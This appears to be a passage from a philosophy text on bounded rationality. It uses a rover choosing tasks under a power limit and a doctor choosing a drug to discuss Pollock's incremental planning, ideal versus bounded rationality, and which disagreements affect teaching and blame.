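The rover's master plan, worth 7, is to take the photograph and measure the wind. It then considers drilling, but it doesn't have enough power for both drilling and the photograph. Replacing the photograph with drilling would make the plan worth 10. Drilling is worth 8 on its own, but the relevant value is the 3 it would add to the master plan.

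The rover always has a plan to act on, and it can keep improving the plan as long as it has time. *Plans And Decisions* (Pollock, 2005) describes decision-making as a process that never finishes and has no precise target. Like satisficing, this approach gives the agent something it can do at every stage.

But improvement can stop short of the best plan. Suppose the rover now thinks of testing the soil. It doesn't have enough power to both drill and test the soil, and replacing the drilling with the test would reduce the master plan's value from 10 to 8. A rover that considers one replacement at a time would reject the idea. It would miss the best plan, which is to test the soil, take the photograph and measure the wind, for a total of 13. If it had thought of the soil test before the drilling, it would have added the test at once. The result therefore depends on the order in which ideas occur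 to the agent.

A defender of expected utility could suggest that the agent should choose the best option among those it has thought of. A finite list always has a best option, so this rule keeps a definite standard and the agent doesn't get stuck. It works well when the list is short. With four tasks there are only 16 combinations, and the rover could check them all. With 40 tasks there are about a trillion, and the agent again needs a method like Pollock's for deciding which to consider. Neither approach determines how long the agent should spend looking for new options.

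### Which disagreements affect what to do

Many of these disputes are about words. A chess player should move before time runs out, whether we say that the ideal rule is only a standard or that it doesn't apply to people at all. Smith and Graham both think a conscientious Dr. Jill would choose drug B. They disagree only about the kind of "ought" involved, which matters to a theory of "ought" but doesn't change the patient's treatment. Graham says she ought rationally to choose B, given the aims of a morally conscientious person, while Smith says she ought morally to choose it.

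Thorstad distinguishes two ways to understand the dispute about rationality. On the first, ideal and bounded rationality are two compatible kinds of assessment. On the second, there is only one kind of rationality, and it takes agents' limits into account. Thorstad prefers the second view but leaves the first open. Someone could switch from one view to the other without changing how they would reason about anything else.

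Other disagreements do have practical consequences. A teacher who thinks coherence is the main aim might train students to make their probabilities add up. A teacher who follows Thorstad would instead teach rules of thumb that work well in the situations the students will face, even if these sometimes produce incoherent beliefs. The two courses could have different results, which experiments could compare. People who disagree about Carr's fictional Lagrange may also disagree about whether to rely on a correct answer that comes without reasoning they can check.

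Blame is another practical matter. Suppose Jill gives her patient drug A and it cures him. She did what was in fact best, so a hospital that judged her only by that standard would not fault her. But if she treated 100 such patients the same way, she would kill about 50 of them. The hospital should discipline her for choosing badly with the information she had. It can also use results from many patients to check whether the guide it expects doctors to follow is a good one.
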